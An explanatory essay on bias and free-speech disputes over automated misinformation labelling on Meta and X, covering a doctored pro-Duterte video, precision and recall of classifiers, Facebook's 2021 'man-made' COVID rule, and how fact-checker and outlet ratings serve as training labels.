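# Bias and free-speech concerns about automated misinformation labelling on social platforms

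## What automated misinformation labelling is and why it is disputed

Automated misinformation labelling is the use of software to flag social media posts as probably false or misleading, or to write the warning or note that readers see attached to them. Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the poster intended to deceive. Meta runs one such system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and X (formerly Twitter) runs a rather different one. Much of the software's work is invisible to users. It ranks posts by how suspect they look, which influences which posts a person will check and, in some countries, which are shown to fewer people in the meantime. Whether this ranking is fair, and whether private companies should do it at all, have been political questions for about a decade.

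### One post on its way through

In March 2025 Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, arrived in the Netherlands under arrest to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. Within days, footage of a protest in Serbia was circulating on Facebook, edited to look like crowds of his supporters in a Dutch street. Somebody had added the on-screen text "Netherland", voices chanting Duterte's name, and a patriotic Tagalog song, "Bayan Ko". The original upload drew about 100,000 views.

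Meta's handling of it is public because one user's complaint reached the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The sequence of events below comes from the Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*.

The post first went through a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort new items into categories, in this case "possible misinformation" and everything else. Such classifiers usually produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it takes action. Meta's *How fact-checking works* mentions some simple signals, including how people respond to a post, whether they report it as false, and whether the comments express disbelief.

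The classifier flagged the video, and Meta put it in a queue for its third-party fact-checkers, outside organisations that rate posts while the platform acts on the ratings. Fact-checkers choose which posts to review from the queue, and none chose this one. Posts that no fact-checker selects drop out of the queue after seven days. Three Philippine fact-checking organisations had already rated very similar videos "False". Meta's matching software applies existing ratings to identical or nearly identical posts, but it treated this video as new because the rated versions lacked its song.

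In the meantime Meta had demoted the post, based only on a prediction. This meant that for a while the post stayed up but appeared lower in the feeds of users outside the United States, so fewer people saw it. Meta never labelled it. When a user reported a reshared copy, Meta closed the report without acting on it, and a human reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The Board agreed that the post should stay up, because it contained nothing that Meta removes, such as false voting dates. It also held that Meta should have attached a "High-Risk" label for deceptive altered media, and that the song was too small a change to make the video a new case.

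A flagged post can therefore be labelled, demoted, removed or left alone, and Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains when each applies. Outside the United States, a post that fact-checkers rate "False", "Altered" or "Partly False" gets a warning and less reach. One rated "Missing Context" generally gets only the warning. Meta reserves removal for falsehoods that could contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, or that interfere with voting. Opinion and the speech of politicians are exempt from fact-checking, though an opinion based on a false factual claim may not be. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, accounts that keep sharing posts rated "False" or "Altered" get reduced reach for 90 days, and pages and groups also lose the ability to earn money.

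The software correctly flagged the Duterte video. But real pro-Duterte crowds also gathered in the Netherlands that month, and the software might well have flagged a genuine clip of one if it had the same song and some disbelieving comments. Meta would then have demoted a true report of a political demonstration, during a political crisis, before any person had looked at it. Defenders of the system can point out that the actual video, a crude fake, reached 100,000 views without a warning because human reviewers could not keep up.

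### Who does what

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, lists three main ways to correct misinformation at scale: professional fact-checkers, enforcement by the platform, and crowds of users. Outside the United States, Meta combines professional fact-checking with its own enforcement. X relies on Community Notes, in which users propose and rate notes that add context to posts.

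The platform holds most of the power in either arrangement. It writes the rules, trains the software, sets the thresholds and decides what a flag or rating does to a post. Fact-checkers have cited this when accused of censorship. After Meta ended its US programme, the heads of the partner organisations told CBS News that they had nothing to do with whether a post was removed, and that the company was the final arbiter. That is accurate for removal but less so for demotion, because under Meta's rules a fact-checker's "False" rating triggers that penalty, even though the company chose it.

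Ordinary users influence labelling more than they may realise, because their reports and sceptical comments feed the classifier. Governments influence it less directly, by passing laws and pressing companies informally. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the speech announcing Meta's change of course, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and "legacy media" had pushed for more and more censorship.

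### A label about AI is not a label about truth

Platforms now also label content that software generated or altered. These labels are easy to confuse with misinformation labels, but they don't indicate whether a post is true. An AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story, and the Duterte video combined real footage of a crowd with a false caption and soundtrack.

X showed a new version of its AI labels in New York in November 2026. An automated system detects posts that may involve AI, and the label explains how the creator seems to have used AI and why the system flagged the post (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Creators can dispute the finding, and X hopes to train the system on their replies. Meta relies partly on users to disclose AI content themselves. In December 2026, it announced that creators who do not disclose realistic AI content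 will lose reach on Facebook and Instagram (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*).

An AI label can also come with a demotion, and an AI detector can wrongly flag an innocent post, as a misinformation classifier can. Meta's rules also connect the two schemes. Once media carries one of Meta's AI labels, fact-checkers may no longer rate it merely for being inauthentic, though they may still rate a separate false claim in it. The "High-Risk" label that the Board wanted for the Duterte video has features of both schemes, because it applies to digitally altered media that is especially likely to deceive the public about something important.

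### Counting the mistakes

A classifier's test score measures how well it agrees with its ground truth, the labels its builders treat as correct when they train and test it. Horne's *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?* describes how much choice goes into those labels. Builders can mark individual claims or whole articles as true or false, or mark whole news outlets as reliable or unreliable, and they often leave out the cases they are unsure about.

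Suppose, then, that the labels are right, and that a system processes 100 posts of which 10 are misinformation. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate posts | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The eight legitimate posts in the "Flagged" column are false positives. Several standard measures come out of the same table:

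- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are misinformation: 8 out of 16, or 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of all misinformation that the system flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of all legitimate posts that the system flags: 8 out of 90, or about 9%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. A perfect system scores 1.

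Accuracy, the share of posts sorted correctly, is 90% here (8 plus 82), but a system that flagged nothing would also score 90%. This is why researchers prefer precision, recall and F1 when misinformation is a small part of the total.

Anyone who ranks systems by F1 in effect assumes that wrongly flagging a true post is as bad as missing a false one, an assumption that matters for free speech. Horne asks whether the two errors are equally bad, and whether readers who see a warning on something credible will keep trusting warnings, but concludes that nobody has studied the consequences of such mistakes thoroughly enough to know.

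The same record can also look harmless or alarming depending on the measure. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, that this was less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes (quoted in the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2025). That is a precision of 80 to 90%. It implies that Meta wrongly removed fewer than two posts in every thousand, but also that it made hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. Kaplan's estimate covers removals for every reason, so it doesn't show how accurate the misinformation classifiers were.

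### From fact-checking partnerships to AI-written notes

Facebook announced its first plan against "fake news" in December 2016, a month after the US presidential election (Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Initiatives, *Debunking Misinformation*, 2025), and partnerships with fact-checking organisations followed. By the end of 2018, machine learning was the main way suspect stories reached those partners (Facebook, *Responding to The Guardian*, 2018). When the pandemic sent many human moderators home in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all said they would rely more on automation and expected more errors. Twitter began piloting what is now Community Notes in January 2021. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with a notes system modelled on X's. On 2 September 2025, X accepted its first AI note writer,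 an automated account that proposes notes for human users to rate. A year later, Meta began testing its own notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, despite objections from the Oversight Board and fact-checkers (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The US midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under Meta's new system (Mantzarlis, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, 2026).

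### The charges and the reply

Critics make three charges, which often arrive together but need different evidence.

One complaint is bias, meaning that mistakes fall more heavily on some people than on others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", and American conservatives had been saying so for years. The complaint comes from more than one side. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes and pointed to a report from the same week that some of them amounted to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. The concern remains when users do the labelling. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, warns that notes could favour a country's dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups. Flag counts alone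 cannot prove bias, because even an even-handed system will flag a group more often if it posts more falsehoods.

Critics also charge that the systems suppress legitimate speech, whoever the speaker is. A classifier could spread its false positives evenly across the political spectrum and still suppress many posts that are true or that address questions experts have not settled. In his statement, Kaplan also conceded that Meta had been "limiting legitimate political debate".

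The broadest criticism is that automated labelling weakens democratic debate. A few companies, sometimes under government pressure, decide what large populations are likely to see, and a demoted post carries no notice that would let anyone contest the decision. Reducing errors would not fully answer this criticism, because it concerns who holds the power and how visibly they use it.

The case for automated labelling begins with the volume of posts. Philippine fact-checkers could not get through all the copies of a single fake video, and no plausible amount of hiring would let people read everything that users post. Platforms therefore need a way to choose what human reviewers look at first, and without a classifier that choice would depend on chance or on who complains loudest.

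Companies are also under pressure to act. The Stanford case study describes how a false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, spread in September 2024 from a small private Facebook group to X and then into the presidential campaign. Bomb threats followed, and the governor sent the highway patrol into the city's schools. A user had written a note on X debunking the story, but it never got enough votes to appear. Advertisers have also pulled their money over content that platforms left up. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 60% of Americans still wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, down from 65% in 2023.

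Defenders say the tools are aids and people make the decisions. In its 2018 account, Facebook stressed that fact-checkers did not have to check anything on the machine-made list. X's team makes a similar case for AI-written notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that a single AI writer, which the team runs itself, produced 52% of the notes that X showed widely in June 2026, and that human raters decided which ones appeared. On this view, the software should be compared with slower human moderation, which also makes mistakes, or with leaving the falsehoods alone, rather than with a system that makes no mistakes.

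This reply is strong where a person reviews a post before the platform acts on the score. It is weaker for cases like the Duterte video, which Meta demoted on a prediction and no fact-checker ever rated. Meta could do without that step, since it had stopped reducing the reach of unreviewed posts in the United States some time before it ended fact-checking there. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes that change as the start of the retreat, because it let hoaxes spread while they waited for a check. Meta kept the demotion in the Philippines, so the same flag could be a suggestion to a fact-checker in one country and a penalty in another, depending on what Meta had chosen.

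## Deciding what counts as misinformation

Before a platform trains a classifier or sets a penalty, it has to decide which posts count as misinformation. The usual definition, false or misleading content, leaves most of that decision open, because "misleading" can describe anything from a doctored photograph to an accurate statistic with an awkward implication. Lawmakers have not settled the matter either. In a panel discussion in The UnPopulist's *In the Age of Social Media*, Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, complained that the first footnote in the European Union's code on disinformation groups misinformation and nearly everything similar under one term, and that companies then had to sort it out.

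### Six kinds of doubtful post

Imagine a measles outbreak in a small town, and six posts about it.

| Kind of post | Example | Harm a label could catch | Legitimate speech it could also catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiably false claim | "The measles vaccine contains a tracking chip." | Made-up reasons to refuse a vaccine | Very little, if the check is right |
| Missing context | "Half the people who caught measles here had been vaccinated." | A true figure that makes a good vaccine look useless | Accurate reporting of the same figure |
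| Misleading framing | "Nurse, 41, dies two weeks after measles jab." | A hint that the vaccine killed her | News of a real death, and her family's questions |
| Unproven claim | "The outbreak started in the county's own clinic." | Rumours that keep patients away | Early warnings that later prove correct |
| Satire | "County to fine parents whose children flinch at the needle." | Hoaxes that use "satire" as cover | Jokes |
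| Opinion | "No government should make a vaccine compulsory." | Campaigns that rest on false claims | Ordinary political argument |

A report that half of a town's measles patients were vaccinated can be true and still mislead. If 95% of residents had been vaccinated, the other 5% accounted for half of the cases, so an unvaccinated resident was 19 times as likely to catch measles as a vaccinated one. Someone who posts the figure without this context may be campaigning against the vaccine, or may just have read it in the county's press release. A platform that labels only verifiable falsehoods will not label the campaigner's post, but if it also labels missing context, it will probably label the press release too.

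In Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, the "Missing Context" rating covers both omission and framing. One example is an unaltered clip of a crowd chanting that it is protesting peacefully, when the full video shows the same crowd starting violence. Satire that a reasonable user would not immediately recognise as satire has a separate rating, which carries no penalty. This leaves a loophole because some publishers of fake stories call their sites satirical as cover, as Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledged.

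Meta's fact-checking programme has no rating for unproven claims. Its *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* excludes posts without a verifiable claim from the programme's focus. But Meta's definition of "False" includes conspiracy theories that may cite true or unverifiable information and "present an implausible conclusion". The same unproven claim can therefore be rated "False", one of the two harshest ratings, or left unrated, depending on whether the fact-checker finds it plausible.

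Whether a post counts as opinion also depends on the fact-checker, who has to decide if it is an opinion or a falsehood presented as one. Under a proposal in a commentary from AEI, a US think tank, fact-checkers would no longer make that decision and would check only claims that anyone can test. They could check the government's figure for the federal budget, but not whether Donald Trump's statements about it are "hollow".

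### The argument from fallibility

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against letting anyone suppress opinions for being false. Mill argued that the suppressed opinion may be true, and that whoever silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. More often, he thought, each side has part of the truth, and the unpopular opinion supplies what the accepted one lacks. Even when the unpopular opinion is entirely false, he argued, disputing it reminds people why the accepted opinion is right. Without such argument, they hold the accepted opinion as a prejudice and would struggle to defend it.

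One objection is that people have to act on their best judgement, even though it is fallible. A health ministry, for example, can't wait for certainty before it recommends a vaccine. Mill answered that relying on an opinion because it has survived open challenge is very different from forbidding the challenge. On this view, a platform may promote official vaccine advice as prominently as it likes. It may also attach a rebuttal to a post, since that adds to the argument. Mill's objection applies to removing the post. Demotion falls between rebuttal and removal, because the challenge still exists but fewer people hear it.

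Szóka answers such complaints by arguing that only governments censor and that nobody has a right to someone else's platform. That may well be correct as American law, but it doesn't address Mill's point about how a society finds out that it is wrong, because a company can take away that ability as easily as a government can.

Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online propaganda, argued on the same panel that the "marketplace of ideas" requires people with different views to argue in the same place, but social media feeds tend to sort people into like-minded groups. People who see a falsehood there may never see the rebuttal. This weakens the case for leaving falsehoods alone, but it supports putting the rebuttal next to the post more than it supports hiding the post.

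### Can fact-checkers be objective?

Platforms mostly rely on fact-checkers instead of judging truth themselves, so much depends on whether fact-checkers can judge it. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, published in *Critical Review*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that much of the practice is unsound. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and that they rate predictions before the events have happened. A sentence such as "unemployment doubled because the governor raised taxes" combines a number that anyone can look up with a causal claim that economists might dispute for years. According to Uscinski and Butler, fact-checkers who give such a sentence a single verdict assume that political facts are never open to interpretation, and so mistake disagreement for lying.

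Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that this criticism generalised from anecdotes, some of them about organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presented data showing that different fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, objected that this agreement does not show the verdicts were accurate, since fact-checkers who share a political outlook would also agree with one another.

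Later work qualifies the finding that fact-checkers are consistent. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, cite Chloe Lim's comparison of two large American fact-checkers. The two rarely examined the same statements, and when they did, they agreed little on the ambiguous ones. A likely reason for the difference is that Amazeen's study counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same, because the organisations' scales did not match (Poynter, 2017).

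The two results are compatible. Fact-checkers seem to agree fairly well on whether something is wrong with a statement, but poorly on how wrong it is. Meta's penalties for repeat offenders depend on how wrong a statement is rated, since "False" ratings count towards them and "Partly False" ones do not. Neither study could rule out the shared bias that Uscinski suspects. To do that, researchers would have to compare fact-checkers with different politics.

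### Facebook and the "man-made" virus

Facebook came to treat an open question about the origin of COVID-19 as closed, but it was cautious at first. Clegg explained in *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) that the company removed falsehoods that could contribute to imminent physical harm, such as fake cures, but left conspiracy theories about the virus's origin to fact-checkers.

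Facebook announced the later changes as dated updates to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post by its vice-president for integrity. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, the company expanded the list of false claims that it would remove. The first new example was that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared the listed claims could be removed entirely from Facebook and Instagram. In a statement that Brief19's *Special Briefing* (2021) reproduced that month, Facebook called the man-made claim a common hoax that several of its fact-checking partners had debunked. Yet a joint mission of international and Chinese experts was still studying the virus's origin, and did not publish its report until March.

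Facebook reversed the rule on 26 May 2021, after 107 days. In its update, the company cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts, and said it would no longer remove the claim. It did not say the claim was true, and it did not exempt the claim from fact-checking.

Facebook's rule covered claims that the virus was man-made, although people often remember it as a ban on the whole lab-leak theory, which includes the possibility that a laboratory leaked a natural virus collected from a bat. The distinction still matters because the evidence for the two claims differs. In a report published by WHO (2025), an advisory group found that the weight of the available evidence favours a spread from animals, but the organisation's director-general insisted that every hypothesis, including a lab leak, must remain under consideration until China shares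 more data. The group was more doubtful about deliberate manipulation, which its chair called "largely unsupported", according to Health Policy Watch. Facebook may well have been right to doubt that the virus was man-made, but it was wrong to call the matter settled and remove posts from people who disagreed.

Enforcement also went beyond the wording. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that, during the controversy, Facebook's software labelled a news article critical of the WHO as misinformation, and the company corrected this only after the outlet complained of censorship.

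### What a classifier would have learned

Suppose a company had trained a classifier on the posts that Facebook removed between February and May 2021. The training data would have included thousands of posts about engineered viruses, nearly all labelled "misinformation", but not the reasoning behind the rule or the fact that it depended on an unfinished investigation. The classifier would probably also have associated the label with words that posts about engineering share with posts about accidental leaks, such as "Wuhan" and "laboratory", and flagged both kinds of post.

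The builders would have noticed little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose they test the classifier on 1,000 posts about COVID-19, of which 100 break the February rules, 40 by calling the virus man-made and 60 by making other banned claims. The classifier flags 36 of the 40, 54 of the 60 and 10 legitimate posts. Precision and recall are both 90%, which looks excellent.

On 26 May the 40 posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made become permissible. The program has not changed, but only 54 of its 100 flags are now correct, so its precision falls to 54%. Its false positive rate rises from about 1% (10 of 900 legitimate posts) to about 5% (46 of 940). Recall stays at 90%, because the program still catches 54 of the remaining 60 misinformation posts. If the builders keep testing it against labels from the spring, they will miss the drop in precision and the rise in false positives, because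 the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels.

Software that copies fact-checkers' verdicts onto matching posts can also spread a mistake, and on a larger scale. Rosen reported that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020 based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, or some 10,000 posts per article. The company can easily undo a wrong verdict by withdrawing it, which removes every copy of the label. The matching also stops at near-copies because, as Meta explains, a small change in wording can make a false claim true. A trained classifier is designed to generalise beyond exact copies, and it contains no single entry for "man-made virus" that an engineer could delete. To fix a mistake, its builders have to correct the training labels and retrain it.

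A language model that searches the web would not depend on stale labels in the same way, but it would still have to choose which sources to rely on. The White House's *Lab Leak* is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", which is hard to reconcile with the WHO's position. Carlson (2026) writes in *Animal spillover?* that the release of former government scientist Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries had reopened the argument by July 2026.

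### Labels that depend on time, place and institution

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues see the lab-leak episode as one case of a general problem. At the University of Bristol, two social scientists met regularly for about eight months with two data scientists who were building a misinformation detector. Together they recorded the points, which they call contingencies, where a reasonable builder could have chosen differently. They conclude that no misinformation classifier can be neutral.

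What counts as misinformation depends on time and place. Facebook ran into trouble because verdicts change over time. Fact-checkers do not always record these changes in a form that software can use. PolitiFact, for example, removed its original assessment of the lab-leak controversy from its database and replaced it with "widely disputed". Place matters because platforms tend to apply one rule to billions of people in very different political situations.

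What counts as misinformation also depends on which institution supplies the verdicts (a scientific body, a fact-checker or a company that rates the reliability of whole outlets) and on who translates them into labels. The Bristol team used verdicts from 115 fact-checking organisations with incompatible scales. It sorted them into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", then dropped "other". It put "half true" under "misinformation", so a politician's half-true remark about taxes got the same label as a claim about microchips in vaccines.

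Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are not relativists. They regard deference to scientists as a bias, but a socially acceptable one that may work. Their fairly modest proposals are that builders disclose their choices, affiliations and funding, and keep re-testing a model as verdicts and local rules change. The re-testing would include labels from different fact-checkers, which could also be used to look for the shared bias that Uscinski suspects. They also want builders to publish how uncertain a model's output is, so that a moderator can add context to a doubtful post instead of penalising it.

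Disclosure would have changed little in February 2021, because Facebook had already announced what it was doing and whom it had consulted. Re-testing would have helped only after 26 May. Reporting uncertainty might have prevented the mistake, if anyone at Facebook had been willing to act on it. The proposals do not specify which institution a company should follow when two disagree. They also come from a single project studied by its own members, who acknowledge this limitation.

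### How far a narrow definition helps

Defenders of labelling can accept much of this and still argue that the hard cases are a minority. DiResta dislikes the word "misinformation" because it is so often applied to claims that are "unknowable in the moment", but is equally firm that some things are known, such as that vaccines do not cause autism and that the Earth is not flat. The harm can also be serious. Clegg's examples from before the pandemic are false information about measles in Samoa that could have helped an outbreak spread, and rumours about the polio vaccine in Pakistan that put health workers at risk. These are the company's own examples, and Clegg gives no measure of how much harm the posts did. Still, public debate seems to lose nothing when a platform removes advice to drink bleach.

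On this view, platforms should define misinformation narrowly, as provably false claims that threaten a specific harm, and leave other claims alone. Mill similarly argued that a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Facebook's own history supports this up to a point. Under its March 2020 rule, Facebook would not have removed a post merely for calling the virus man-made. The company later added that claim to a list meant to address vaccine hesitancy, without explaining how a theory about the virus's origin would cause physical harm. The narrow rule failed because Facebook did not keep to it, during months when US officials were pressing platforms about pandemic posts. A written definition does not stop a company from adding claims to its list, and by July 2022 Facebook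 was removing 80 distinct claims about COVID-19 and its vaccines, according to Meta (2022). Even the narrow rule protected posts about the virus's origin only from removal, because Facebook could still demote them once a fact-checker had rated them "False".

A harm test still requires a platform to know what is true. The WHO did not recommend masks for healthy members of the public until June 2020, so a platform that had removed whatever contradicted the WHO in April would have removed posts urging people to wear them. When Meta asked its Oversight Board to review the policy, it said that information about the virus had been "sparse and sometimes contradictory" when removals began. This was part of Meta's case for having acted, since people had little reliable advice to set against a rumour. But a censor is also most likely to be wrong when information is sparse and contradictory, so for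 a new disease the arguments from harm and from fallibility are strongest at the same time.

A narrow definition has the opposite drawback of excluding the true statistic that makes a good vaccine look useless and the headline about the nurse. A platform that wants to answer those posts needs a response milder than removal, and probably milder than demotion. Unproven claims need a milder response too. DiResta would call them rumours, which at least makes clear that nobody has the answer yet. A note that investigators had not established the virus's origin would have been accurate on 8 February and 26 May 2021, and it would still be accurate now.

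## Choosing the truth labels a system learns from

A classifier has to learn from ground truth, usually thousands of posts or articles that already carry a label, because it cannot learn from a written definition of misinformation. Builders get these labels from four main sources: fact-checkers who judge individual claims, organisations that rate whole news outlets, politically balanced panels of ordinary people, and a platform's own users.

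| Source of labels | What people judge | Cost | Coverage | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | One claim | High, because experts research each item | Small, and mostly false claims | Which claims they pick, and how strictly they judge |
| Source-level labels | A whole outlet | Low, because one rating labels every article | Wide for well-known outlets, none for posts without a link | Criteria that favour some kinds of outlet, and true articles that share a bad rating |
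| Balanced lay panels | One article or headline | About a dollar an article in one trial | As much as the builder pays for | Mistakes that both sides share, and minorities the balance leaves out |
| Users' ratings | A note on a post | Very low for the platform | Whatever users choose to rate | Who takes part, and organised voting |

### Verdicts on single claims

Fact-checkers' verdicts come closest to what a platform wants to know, but they are slow to produce and scarce. At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, three experts check a statement and the whole team decides the verdict, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). *FACTors* (2025), one of the largest collections, holds 118,112 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published over three decades.

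The collections also contain few claims rated true. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those from Snopes, another American fact-checker, ended in a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". Developers who need examples of legitimate posts therefore have to find most of them elsewhere, perhaps in ordinary news reports. The classifier may then learn to tell a rumour from a news report, which is much easier than telling a false rumour from a true one.

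True posts that look doubtful are common. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined posts that X users asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, though a second AI model agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a sample. If the 51.4% figure is even roughly right, fact-checkers' archives contain few examples of a kind of post that a classifier will very often have to label.

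How much fact-checkers agree depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, and the two gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. After the researchers set aside differences in rating scales, focus, wording and timing, only one real contradiction remained. In a typical disagreement, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for their offices had gone up. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in how the Washington Post and PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statements as president. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was false or misleading. But the Post's database contained only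 statements it had already judged false or misleading, which left little room for disagreement on that point.

Fact-checkers agree less when researchers give them the same items to assess independently. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professionals to research 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected as worth checking. All three chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their ratings of the articles' accuracy had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. In a trial round, the researchers asked the fact-checkers to discuss their differences and found that they had disagreed for considered reasons rather than through carelessness. A later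 test on 188 posts from X, which Wack and Warren cite, found 59.3% agreement among three hired fact-checkers.

Much of the disagreement between people who label claims seems to be about how strict to be. In *NewsBench* (2026), a project to evaluate AI-written news, experts judging whether claims were factual scored only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' written reasons showed that they mostly saw the same facts but differed over how much inaccuracy to tolerate. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because people find different evidence. Annotators in *Ev2R* (2024), who judged claims from evidence that software had already collected, scored 0.73 on the same scale, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

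A single real contradiction in 749 claims is an excellent result for fact-checkers' reputation. It helps a classifier much less, because the классifier's training data contains the two differing labels but no information about office budgets. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study based on interviews with fact-checkers, reports that Full Fact in Britain publishes its verdicts as sentences. A builder therefore has to assign each one a category. Several of the fact-checkers interviewed struggled to explain how they reached a verdict, and one spoke of "instinct". Allen and colleagues warn against training a model on a single fact-checker's ratings, which they say builders often do.

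### Ratings of whole outlets

Builders can get far more labels by rating a news outlet once and applying that rating to everything it publishes. Two of the best-known suppliers of outlet ratings are NewsGuard, a company whose ratings have prompted action by a US regulator, and the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

NewsGuard's journalists score an outlet from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists their weights:

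- not repeatedly publishing false content: 22 points
- gathering and presenting information responsibly: 18
- regularly correcting errors: 12.5
- handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly: 12.5
- avoiding deceptive headlines: 10
- disclosing ownership and financing: 7.5

Three smaller criteria, including the labelling of advertisements, make up the remaining 17.5 points. Researchers usually follow NewsGuard in treating a source that scores below 60 as unreliable.

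An outlet that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78 and pass. One that met that criterion but failed the next three on the list would score 57 and count as unreliable. In practice these failures probably occur together, since an outlet that publishes falsehoods is unlikely to be careful about corrections. But the score measures journalistic practice, and a classifier's builders use it as a label for truth.

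According to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), Media Bias/Fact Check reviews at least ten headlines and five stories per outlet and rates its factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10. A score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low". Five stories is a small sample for an outlet that may publish hundreds a week. The site also rates political bias, and builders need to keep the two ratings separate. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), which introduced a widely used set of news articles for training classifiers, describes a score that averaged an outlet's sourcing with its wording, choice of stories and political affiliation. A builder who used that average to measure reliability would put politics into the truth labels.

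Source-level labels cover many articles but leave out most posts. On Bluesky, 8.7% of posts contained a link, and NewsGuard's ratings covered 16% of those, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). That is about 1.4% of all posts. A video uploaded directly, such as the one of the fake pro-Duterte crowd, has no outlet to rate. Coverage also depends on country. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a large composite set of ratings included 40.9% of the British and American news outlets that appeared in search results but lacked most of the Brazilian ones.

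That composite comes from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which compared six sets of expert ratings, including those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the researchers interpreted as substantial agreement on which outlets are better than others. They then estimated missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into one score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 websites. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish composites that include them.

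Raters who rank sites similarly can still disagree about which ones are unreliable. A cut-off of 0.6 would label 80% of the sites in one set of ratings unreliable but only 29% of those in another, partly because the raters had looked at different sites. Scores for the same outlet can also differ widely, as with Common Dreams, a left-wing site that scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with a group of professional fact-checkers. Outsiders have trouble checking NewsGuard's ratings for such differences because NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of them as examples.

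### Balanced panels and users

Allen and colleagues wanted labels for individual articles that nobody could dismiss as the work of liberal fact-checkers. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, showed them only each article's headline and opening lines, plus the publisher's name in some cases, and averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Individuals were often wrong, but when participants saw the publisher's name, the average rating from as few as eight people correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. A panel of ten cost roughly $0.90 per article.

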